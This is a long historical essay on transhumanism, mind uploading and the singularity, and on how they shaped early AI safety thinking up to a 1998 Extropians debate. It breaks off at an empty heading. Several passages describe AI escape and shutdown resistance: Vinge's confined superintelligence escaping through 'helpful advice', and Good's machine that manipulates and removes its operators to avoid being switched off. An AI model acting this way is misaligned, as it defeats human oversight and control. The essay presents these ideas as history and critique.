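# Mind uploading, the singularity and the transhumanist roots of AI safety

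## Transhumanism, mind uploading, the singularity and AI safety explained

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Many transhumanists have hoped for mind uploading, which means transferring or copying a person's mind to a computer. Many have also expected a singularity, the predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world so much that ordinary forecasting no longer works. Some of the first people to argue that advanced AI could be dangerous came from this movement, and they helped start AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. People disagree about how much the field still owes to that background.

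### Transhumanism

Max More, a British-born philosopher who wrote transhumanism's first full doctrine, defined it in 1990 as a family of philosophies of life that seek to continue and speed up the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form through science and technology. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More explains that humanists rely on education and culture to improve people, whereas transhumanists also want to change the body and the brain. Transhumanists regard human nature as one point on an evolutionary path and see no special reason to be loyal to it. They use "posthuman" for a being that has overcome ageing, disease and present mental limits.

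Insiders and outsiders disagree about how much else transhumanism includes. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Farman (2022) puts the mind at the centre. On Farman's account, transhumanists hold that the mind reduces to information, that machines can therefore become conscious, and that an inevitable acceleration of technology will make flesh-and-blood humans obsolete. More, a transhumanist himself, rejects much of this. He writes that no transhumanist thinks progress is truly inevitable and that no particular prediction is essential to the view, since some expect a singularity while others expect uneven progress that depends on economic and social conditions. More has an interest in keeping the definition modest, but his definition does fit the variety of people who have called themselves transhumanists. Farman's description fits the strand that took an interest in AI.

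The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement. Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme*, found that the French engineer Jean Coutrot lectured on "transhumanisme" in May 1939. Writers often credit the word to Julian Huxley, the British evolutionary biologist who became the first head of UNESCO, and wrongly date it to 1927 or 1957. The historian Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, found that Huxley tried out the term in a private note of 11 February 1951, as a name for "the religion of the future". Huxley used it publicly that April, in lectures in Washington, and brought it to a wider audience with an essay in 1957. Coutrot was a friend of Huxley's brother, the novelist Aldous, so the word may have passed through the family, though Dard and Moatti doubt that anyone can now settle the point.

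Huxley's idea differed somewhat from the modern one. He believed that natural selection had done nearly all it could and that humanity now had to direct its own evolution, and he supported eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. But Farman points out that Huxley's 1957 essay contains none of his usual predictions about technology and dwells on "techniques of spiritual development".

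Later transhumanists may not have taken even the name from Huxley. More says that the modern movement coined the term itself and learned of Huxley's usage only years later, but Dunér's evidence casts some doubt on this. A book on the reading list that More printed with his 1990 manifesto mentions Huxley's "trans-humans", and a 1991 glossary in More's magazine credits "transhuman" to Huxley and "transhumanism" to More. He may well have arrived at the longer word independently, but he could easily have come across Huxley's vocabulary.

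Transhumanism grew out of hopes for longer life. In the 1960s Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, promoted cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death so that later medicine might revive them. He also speculated that a person might live on in a machine. F. M. Esfandiary, an Iranian-born writer who renamed himself FM-2030, taught classes on the future human in New York from 1966 and gathered a circle of optimistic futurists.

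In 1988 More and Tom Bell launched the magazine *Extropy* in California. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, and used it to mean intelligence, order and the drive to improve. Their followers, the Extropians, were mostly libertarian, and many worked with computers. An email list followed in 1991 and hosted early debates on AI. A series of conferences began in 1994.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to bring together transhumanists of all political views and win some academic respect. More's Extropy Institute was still active in 2004, when More records it holding an online summit, so Farman must be wrong that the association emerged from the institute's dissolution. The association, later renamed Humanity+, had only about 3,000 members in the mid-2000s, so any influence the movement had on AI safety did not come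 from its size.

### Mind uploading

The proposed method of uploading is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and simulating it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The process has three broad steps.

1. Scan. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope, in enough detail to show the neurons and the connections between them.
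2. Model. Software traces the wiring through the stack of images. Researchers then add mathematical models of how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, because a picture of a dead cell does not show what the living cell did.
3. Run. A powerful computer carries out the whole model, with a robot body or a virtual world to supply sensations and receive commands.

The running simulation of a particular person's brain is an emulation, or in the economist Robin Hanson's shorter word an "em".

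Even if all of this worked, and the program talked, remembered and made decisions just as the person had, it might not have a mind. The idea that it would have one assumes functionalism, the philosophical view that a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of. Functionalists define a belief by its causal role, meaning the perceptions and other mental states that produce it and the further states and actions it leads to. On this view, if electronic parts can fill the same role, they can hold the same belief.

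More illustrates this by imagining surgeons gradually replacing a person's neurons with synthetic parts that support the same level of function. A functionalist expects the same mind and personality to persist throughout. More rejects some critics' claim that supporters of uploading believe in a soul that can exist without a body. On the functionalist view, a mind always needs a physical medium, though not necessarily a biological one.

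Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue can accept every engineering step in uploading and still hold that the emulation feels nothing. Functionalism also leaves open whether a person survives uploading. If the scan left the original person alive, both the original and the copy could claim to be that person, and a functionalist could accept that the copy has a mind but deny that the original has moved into it. Transhumanists disagree about this. For some purposes these questions don't matter, because an emulation that only behaved like a careful scientist could still do a careful scientist's work.

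### Three senses of "singularity"

People who argue about the singularity are often arguing about different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had started out on the Extropian mailing list, distinguished three schools of thought in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which he had helped to found as the Singularity Institute. He attributed to each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

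Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, represents the idea of accelerating change. The core claim is that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, while people expect the future to bring only about as much change as they have already lived through. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) reproduces Kurzweil's definition of the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at today's rate. In the strong version, technology follows smooth, usually exponential curves, and forecasters can use them to predict when inventions will arrive.

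In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) describes the singularity as a point where prediction fails and "our models must be discarded", because minds greater than human would be driving events. Faster progress without such minds would not count as a singularity. The strong version of the claim is that the future past this point is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky explains the reasoning with chess: to know where a champion program will move, you would have to play as well as it does. But a spectator can still predict that the champion will win without knowing which moves it will make.

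In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Yudkowsky compares the strong version of this idea to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads, on average, to *k* further improvements of similar size, one initial improvement yields a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is 0.5, the series adds up to 2 and the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred improvements, and growth continues until it meets a physical limit. Much of the debate over an intelligence explosion is about whether *k* would exceed 1, and for how long.

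The core claims are compatible, but the strong ones contradict each other. A forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to 2099 is making the kind of prediction that Vinge's horizon rules out, and is also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after machines have taken over the research. Yudkowsky was not neutral when he classified these views, since he listed himself beside Good as an advocate of the explosion. Still, his division has lasted, and LessWrong, the website that grew up around his writings, uses it in its entry on the singularity. Yudkowsky wrongly credits Vinge with coining the word "singularity". Vinge quotes an earlier use by the mathematician John von Neumann, who seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind.

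AI safety borrowed most from the third sense, and it also adopted several terms. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. A seed AI begins below human level and is designed to improve itself. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people describe it by its speed and by how many actors take part.

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" one that needs more chip production as well. The software feedback loop is likely to start first and run fastest, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

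Uploading and the intelligence explosion are independent claims, so refuting one would not refute the other. Emulations might not lead to an explosion, since an emulation might run at the speed of the original brain and be no better than the original person at designing computers. An explosion could also happen without uploading. Good's argument depends on machines being skilled at design, and it would hold even if those machines had no experiences and nobody ever scanned a brain. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence (AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement), and uploading was not among them. Still, each could help bring about the other, because fast, copyable emulations could do AI research and a superintelligence might work out how to scan brains.

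### What AI safety covers

Some AI safety researchers study alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or humanity intend. Others test models for dangerous capabilities, look inside them to find out how they produce their answers, harden them against hostile inputs, or draft rules for the companies that build them.

People disagree about what unites all this. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare three answers. The broadest, which they favour, includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so research on bias, privacy and misinformation fully counts. The second restricts the field to catastrophic harm from future systems, and they show that this view is common in practice. For example, the creators of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, said their main reason for creating it was that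 misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and includes only work that uses engineering methods, which would exclude philosophical arguments about whether capable machines would seek power.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad definition because it explains what such different projects have in common, and because it should lead to less harm, since the boundaries of a field affect who gets funding and whose advice governments seek. They respond to the worry that the definition includes everything by saying that it excludes plenty, such as work on the legitimacy of AI's power or on justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed. They are arguing about how people ought to use the term. A defender of the narrow usage could answer that preventing human extinction and auditing a hiring program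 require different skills, whatever the label.

The narrow sense of AI safety matters most for the history of ideas. Vinge and the Extropians plausibly influenced the part of the field that deals with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Their influence isn't needed to explain why engineers worry about biased software.

### Five channels of influence

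Transhumanism could have shaped that part of AI safety through people and institutions, money, the choice of problems, technical thought experiments, and values. Each kind of influence needs a different kind of evidence to establish it.

The links between transhumanism and AI safety are easiest to document through people and institutions. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Dunér counts both that institute and Yudkowsky's among the organizations close to transhumanist ideas. But people change their minds, so someone's involvement in both fields does not show that they brought transhumanist beliefs into AI safety.

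Transhumanism influenced AI safety through money if donors with transhumanist sympathies paid for work that would not otherwise have been done. Farman ties the movement's growth to Silicon Valley wealth, but this is relevant to AI safety only where the money reached safety researchers and affected their work.

Expecting an intelligence explosion also makes some problems look more urgent than others. If a system might soon become too capable for people to correct, its designers have to get its goals right beforehand rather than rely on repairing faults after release. Yudkowsky's early programme of Friendly AI, his name from about 2000 for superintelligence designed to be benevolent, followed this reasoning.

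Technical thought experiments are a less obvious route. For instance, a researcher can define an AI's goal as whatever a simulated person would conclude after long reflection, without believing that anyone will ever build such an upload.

Transhumanism's influence on AI safety is hardest to trace in values. A transhumanist who hopes for an immense posthuman future has a special reason to fear extinction. Similar reasoning appears in longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Longtermism has adherents in the rationalist community around Yudkowsky's writings and LessWrong, and many in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways of doing good and has been a major funder of AI safety. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres treat these movements and several others as a single bundle of ideologies,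 for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL. However, similarity alone does not show that these values came from transhumanism, since a person can want humanity to survive without wanting to become posthuman.

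## The first arguments for an intelligence explosion and for uploading, 1959–1993

The British statistician I. J. Good made the argument for an intelligence explosion almost thirty years before the Extropians' magazine appeared. He had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. The documentary maker James Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two men talked about intelligent machines and automatic chess players at Bletchley Park, the codebreaking centre.

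### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

John von Neumann had come close to the idea in lectures in 1949. He argued that machines above a critical size can build machines more complex than themselves, a process that "can become explosive", while those below it can build only simpler ones. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about catastrophic risk from AI, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) counts this as a precursor of Good's argument, though von Neumann was discussing complexity, not intelligence.

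In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought this could lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

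Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that later writers quote. It runs roughly as follows.

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it could design something better than itself.
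4. Each new machine could do the same in its turn, and the improvements would be large and quick.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good left step 4 unstated, though the argument depends mostly on it. Without it, the argument shows only that each machine could be somewhat better than its designer. If the gains kept shrinking, the process would die out even though every machine improved on the one before, as in a chain reaction with *k* below 1. An explosion also requires that each redesign not take much longer than the last. Good said the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he gave no reason in the paragraph to expect large gains rather than small ones. Decades later, Yudkowsky started a long paper on the returns to reinvested intelligence from the same paragraph.

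Step 1 also assumes a lot. A machine that outdid people at mathematics but was very bad at designing computers would not start the process. Good's reason for thinking that people could build an ultraintelligent machine was partly economic. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would not be worth the cost, but thought it "fairly probable" that for double the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent. Both the doubling and his forecast that such a machine would more probably than not arrive in the twentieth century were guesses, and the forecast turned out to be wrong. His prediction about the method was better. IBM had asked him in 1960 to assess the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and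 he came to expect that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

Good concluded that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people who quote the paragraph often omit this condition. It is also somewhat circular, since people would need a docile machine before it could tell them how to keep machines docile. In 1959 Good had advised giving the machines the right aim, which avoids the circularity, but he did not explain how to do it.

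Good's 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine," and was not mainly intended as a warning. Barrat connects this claim to the Cold War and to Good's experience of machines that had helped to win a war. In 1962 Good had written that intelligent machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and would need to, because they would cause unemployment and, by eliminating disease, overpopulation.

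Late in life, in an autobiographical note for a 1998 award, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines. He had already named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, so his view of the odds had changed, though Barrat treats the note as a reversal.

### Moravec's uploading procedure

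In Good's account, people start the intelligence explosion and then mostly live with the results. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted people to take part in it. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) presented uploading as a solution to "the annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines will overtake people in every area and shut them out of everything interesting.

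Moravec's best-known account of how to upload a mind is in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes a patient undergoing the operation.

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who stays fully conscious. It rests a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain, with a cable running from the hand to a computer.
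2. The hand scans the top few millimetres of tissue. Magnetic resonance gives a chemical map, and tiny antennas pick up the pulses passing between neurons.
3. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer, and runs it on the same inputs that the real layer is getting. Patient and surgeon compare the two sets of signals, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they match almost perfectly.
4. The patient presses a button. For as long as the button is down, electrodes override the neurons and send the simulation's output to the rest of the brain. The patient should feel no difference.
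5. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the layer of tissue, which no longer affects anything.
6. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer. This continues until the skull is empty.
7. The surgeon lifts out its hand, and the old body dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the patient wakes in a new body connected to the simulation.

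Slicing up a preserved brain, the usual proposal for whole brain emulation, would yield only its structure. Moravec's surgeon also records the brain at work and checks each piece of the model against the original tissue before destroying that tissue. The patient never loses consciousness, so it is hard to identify a moment of death. But Moravec assumes the surgeon has "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture", and gaining that understanding was, and still is, most of the scientific problem. Pressing the button also can't show whether the simulated layer contributes any experience of its own. If the simulation sends the right signals, the rest of the brain will behave as before and the patient will report no difference either way.

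After the operation, Moravec's patient can turn a dial and think a thousand times faster. They can make backups, travel by laser beam, run as several copies and later merge the copies' memories. They can also take on other people's memories and skills. Moravec thought the incentive to do this would be overwhelming, and that in the long run "you will remember mostly other people's experiences". The procedure was supposed to let individuals keep up with the machines, but it would eventually merge them into a common pool.

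Early readers were divided. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, advised Harvard University Press to publish the book. He found some of its ideas convincing and others not, and expected most readers to do the same. The physicist Roger Penrose, writing in The New York Review of Books, quoted the book's description of the end of the operation and called the vision horrific.

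### A person as a pattern

Moravec held that a person is the pattern and process going on in their head and body, and that "the rest is mere jelly". On this view, which he called "pattern identity", the patient survives the operation if the process continues. He contrasted it with "body identity", which assumes that a person is the stuff their body is made of. Someone who holds that view could accept that the operation works and still say that it kills the patient and builds an impostor.

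He argued for this by comparing a person to a message. The sentence "I am not jelly" might pass from his brain through a keyboard and a computer into thousands of printed books, but it would still be one message, and it would exist until the last copy was gone. Likewise, if a machine scanned a traveller, took the body apart and built two duplicates elsewhere, both would be the traveller at first.

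Unlike a printed sentence, a person keeps changing, so the duplicates would drift apart. Moravec held that if one were destroyed at the moment of arrival, nothing would be lost, because the other could still think or do anything the first might have. Destroying one after a year of separate life, however, would be the murder of a unique human being. In his view, the loss would grow gradually between these two points, and a recent backup would save most of a person but not all.

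If the pattern view is right, the slow operation is unnecessary. Moravec agreed, offering an instant scan and copy as an alternative and describing the fear that "the real you" would be left behind as an understandable mistake. The layer-by-layer version helps to persuade people who don't yet hold the pattern view, but it can't prove the view, since a believer in body identity can say that the surgeon killed the patient slowly. The message comparison likewise shows that some things survive copying, but not that a person does. Many later philosophers have raised this objection.

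### Why Moravec wanted to hurry

Moravec did not think the machines would be harmless. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1976, revised 1978), an early version of his argument, lists their advantages over people. They would be cheaper to make and maintain, work tirelessly in places such as deep space, and be able to redesign themselves. However benevolent they were designed to be, he wrote, "homo sapiens will simply be outclassed". He expected communities with more machines and fewer people to expand faster, until the ratio of people to machines approached zero.

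Moravec still wanted to build such machines. In the passage of *Mind Children* that Muehlhauser quotes, he asks why anyone should rush into an era of machines that threaten our existence, and answers that "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". He argues that sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit, the sun will expand or something else will go wrong. A bigger and more competent culture can cope with bigger disasters, which are rarer, so a culture that grows quickly enough has some chance of surviving forever.

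The mathematics is sound. If a civilisation faces a 10% risk of destruction every century, its chance of lasting fifty centuries is about half of one percent and keeps falling towards zero after that. If growth halves the risk each century, starting from 10%, the chance of surviving forever is about 81%.

But Moravec was arguing for the survival of a culture, and he counted machines as its rightful heirs. In the 1970s essay he wrote that the universe would go to a descendant of "our culture, but not our genes", and that this "may not be as bad as it sounds". By 1986 he had concluded that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on alone or with uploaded people among them. For anyone who wants human beings to survive, the machines are a hazard too, along with the virus and the asteroid, so growing faster may raise the total risk. Most of the natural disasters he cited are also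 too rare to justify haste. The expansion of the sun, for example, is a few billion years away.

In 1989 Moravec predicted that a supercomputer would match the human brain's computing power in a little over twenty years, and a personal computer in forty. He based this on the falling price of computing and an estimate of the retina's processing. The retina has a million nerve fibres, each carrying ten results a second, and he estimated that a computer would need about a hundred instructions per result, or a billion instructions per second in total. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got 10 trillion instructions per second. His forecast was later than the one he made in the 1970s, when he expected hardware equal to a human brain within ten years.

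### Vinge's 1993 paper

Vernor Vinge presented his paper on the singularity at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. All of his four routes to superhuman intelligence except biological enhancement depend on better hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades. From this trend, he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had already been making such promises for about thirty years, Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open as of December 2026.

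Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people assumed, in which case the computers of the day could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. If the minority was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work. The world would then have very powerful computers, but nothing that would ever "wake up".

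Vernor Vinge did not think governments could stop the singularity if it was possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else developed it first.

Vinge also did not think anyone could keep a superhuman machine confined. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and examining their output before using it. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, the prisoner would experience a year in about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge argued that the prisoner would surely find a way out within a few years of subjective time. In one version of the paper, the prisoner escapes by giving the masters "helpful advice".

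The prisoner in the thought experiment has ample time to think, but thinking alone would not get anyone out of a perfectly sealed room. The data link gives the prisoner a chance to escape, and the owners need it because a machine with no output is useless to them. Vinge also considered this the easy case. He called a fast human-like mind "weakly superhuman" and expected a truly superhuman mind to differ from a person as a person differs from a dog, which would gain no human insight from a thousand years of extra thinking.

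Vinge thought that building rules into the machine's mind would fail, because rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted machine, and commercial competition would favour the dangerous models. This argument depends on how much ability the rules would take away, which he did not estimate.

If all this failed, the result might be "the physical extinction of the human race". He could imagine worse outcomes, such as minds roughly equal to ours being kept as components inside larger systems. But in the same paper he also described immortality, a golden age, and humans becoming their own successors as possible outcomes.

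Vinge preferred intelligence amplification, which means using computers to extend human minds instead of replacing them. He thought it would be much easier than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a person. He suggested teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, better tools for group work, and brain implants. He noted that even an implant carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. He also thought people badly underestimated the internet, which he saw as a rapidly developing tool that combined humans and machines.

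Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was a safer route, but he admitted that he could not show it. He wrote that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one shaped by humans' millions of years of evolved competitiveness.

### Warnings before the Extropians

Vinge praised Good for seeing the runaway process but complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". The complaint fits Good's 1965 paper, the only one Vinge cited, but Muehlhauser's timeline shows that it is unfair to Good's work as a whole.

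In 1970 Good answered the suggestion that people could always switch off an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians. He called for an association to study the matter and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In 1982 he suggested that people might build the machine first and ask it to settle ethics, since philosophers had not done so in 2,500 years.

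As early as 1863, the novelist and satirist Samuel Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors, and recommended destroying every machine. Turing argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Yorick Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019) quotes another warning Turing gave in 1951, that even if "turning off the power at strategic moments" worked, people would feel "greatly humbled".

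Muehlhauser leaves out the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), who pointed out that people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, when criticism comes too late. Muehlhauser does include Maxwell Cade, who in 1966 set out a dilemma much like Vinge's. If a government restricts what its superhuman machine may know, the machine becomes less useful, but lifting the restrictions hands over control of the country. Cade expected rivalry between nations to push governments to hand over control.

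The timeline makes the past look a little tidier than it was. Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute at the time, labels old texts with his colleagues' vocabulary. For example, he describes a 1977 novel about a program that fakes its own death as an early case of the "treacherous turn". He also mostly shows the order in which ideas appeared, not whether one influenced another. Good could well have picked up some of his ideas from Turing, but nothing in the timeline shows that he owed anything to Butler. Even so, the quotations are clear enough without the labels, and Muehlhauser had no obvious reason to play down his own circle's originality.

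By 1970, eighteen years before the Extropians' magazine appeared, writers had already described the intelligence explosion, the trouble with off switches, the importance of a machine's goals and the pressure of international competition, so the worry about intelligent machines did not originate with transhumanists. A text that combines great hopes for AI with fear of it may also come from someone who isn't a transhumanist. Good combined them in 1959, but he hoped for machines that would serve people, and his hopes did not involve people becoming posthuman.

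The early writers lacked a following. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential safety, describes most thinking about alignment and human-level AI before 2000 as "extremely speculative". Good's association did not appear by his 1980 deadline, and his 1970 paper had so little effect that Vinge, who was looking for this kind of argument, wrote in 1993 as if Good had never made it.

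## From hastening the singularity to making it safe, 1991–2005

The Extropians' email list gave arguments about intelligent machines a steady readership, which Good never had. In the 1990s some of its members wanted a superintelligence as soon as possible. By 2003 two members, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, were arguing that safety mattered more than speed. They reached this view in different ways, and Yudkowsky first had to give up an argument he had believed for years.

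### The Extropians list

The sociologist James Hughes writes in *The Politics of Transhumanism* that the list and its offshoots attracted thousands of subscribers, but most Extropians had never met another Extropian. A few did meet socially. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995) describes a Sunday in a Los Angeles apartment where a young man called Jay Prime Positive explained what sort of body he wanted after he uploaded. The British newspaper The Observer, which ran the piece, introduced the group as "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult".

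*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable copy of the archive, originally held 130,000 messages written by about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. AI was one subject among many, along with Mars, cryonics, nanotechnology, morality and politics. Wikipedia's list of notable members includes Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and Julian Assange. Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, whose work on digital money helped lead to Bitcoin, were also members. Membership shows only that someone joined, not that they cared about AI or agreed with anyone. There is better evidence for Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson, who all took part in the same debate in 1998.

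### The 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity

Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he asked 34 people to comment on Vernor Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, including Hanson himself. Good, Moravec and Drexler were invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to each comment, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list.

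Vinge said the commenters most often attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He had compared people trying to understand such minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that people, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly and already have theories of language, logic and computation that apply to other kinds of minds. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that even a superintelligence would face limits, such as the speed of light, so forecasters could at least rule some futures out. Finney observed that butterflies predict people well enough for their own purposes, because they treat humans as large animals and keep away.

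Bostrom's objection matters most for AI safety. He wrote that if nobody could foresee anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because they could not tell which actions would help. He thought people could foresee quite a lot by asking what values the first superintelligence would have, since it could reshape the world to suit those values.

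Vinge kept his intuition about the goldfish but admitted he had no decisive argument for it. He said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible.

The other main dispute was about speed. In a post on *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson complained that Vinge expected within a few years what most people would accept as possible over a billion years. He asked readers to imagine an engineer whose job is to make itself 1% smarter. If the job stays equally hard, each round takes less time than the last, and its intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. But people tend to make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and further study eventually adds less. Average IQ scores had risen a lot during the century, but at a steady rate. Better computer tools had made engineers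 far more productive without speeding up Moore's law.

Max More doubted the speed for more practical reasons and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that minds that thought like people, only faster, would still have to run experiments, wait for the results, raise money and work with slower organisations.

In fifteen posts that Hanson later selected from the open discussion, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argue over a calculation by Yudkowsky. The calculation assumes that computer speeds double every two years and that machines as capable as people take over the research. The first doubling takes the machines two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, computing power would become infinite four years after the machines took over.

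Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast computers improved. He also doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers would halve the doubling time.

Yudkowsky agreed that his calculation did not describe a plausible situation and said he had meant it only to illustrate positive feedback. He wrote that he believed in the singularity because he thought he could bring it about himself. Given computing power equal to a human brain and help on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he expected to have a superhuman intelligence running within five years, and the singularity between one hour and one year after that. Hanson had asked whether improvements would get harder as the easy ones ran out. Yudkowsky's reply did not answer this, because a process with positive feedback can still die out.

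Vinge argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Humans solve problems much faster than evolution can because they can run simulations in their heads. Computers can run simulations faster than brains, so they should bring a similar jump. Hanson replied that economic growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brains stayed equally fast, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century with little effect on growth. Finney thought computers might not yet have reached the point where they mattered. That was possible, but it gave no particular reason to expect a jump within years rather than decades.

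On 16 September Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that continued technical progress would plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence, and that progress after that would be harder to understand than before. He sorted the possible outcomes into no singularity, a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff", terms that AI safety researchers still use. He thought a very hard takeoff the most likely, followed by no singularity, because people might never learn to manage complicated software. Hanson replied "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and was not willing to defend his opinions about how fast those changes would come.

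The hard takeoff Vinge feared most was one in which two states had military programmes to build a superintelligence, each spying on the other and convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. He thought the risks they took in the final hours might cause human extinction. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, was less worried that one group would get far ahead. The United States had failed to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons, and he expected many developers to compete to build superintelligence too.

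In hindsight, the most important disagreement was about values. Yudkowsky warned readers that his first allegiance was to the singularity, "not humanity". He argued that superintelligences would be better than people at working out the ultimate good and more likely to act on it. He thought it was "a hideously bad idea" to give an AI an arbitrary goal such as serving humans, because the AI might come to understand "serve" or "humans" in an unintended way.

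Bostrom argued in the same debate that a superintelligence would keep whatever basic values it started with. He could imagine one whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. But he found it hard to see why anybody would build it, and he expected a superintelligence to have bad values only if its makers made a serious mistake. AI safety researchers have mostly agreed that a superintelligence could have such a purpose, but they worry much more than he did then that its makers will make a serious mistake.

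Vinge found Yudkowsky's comments appealing but distrusted them for that reason. He noted that many successful ideologies have told people that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not that was true.

### Yudkowsky's case for speed

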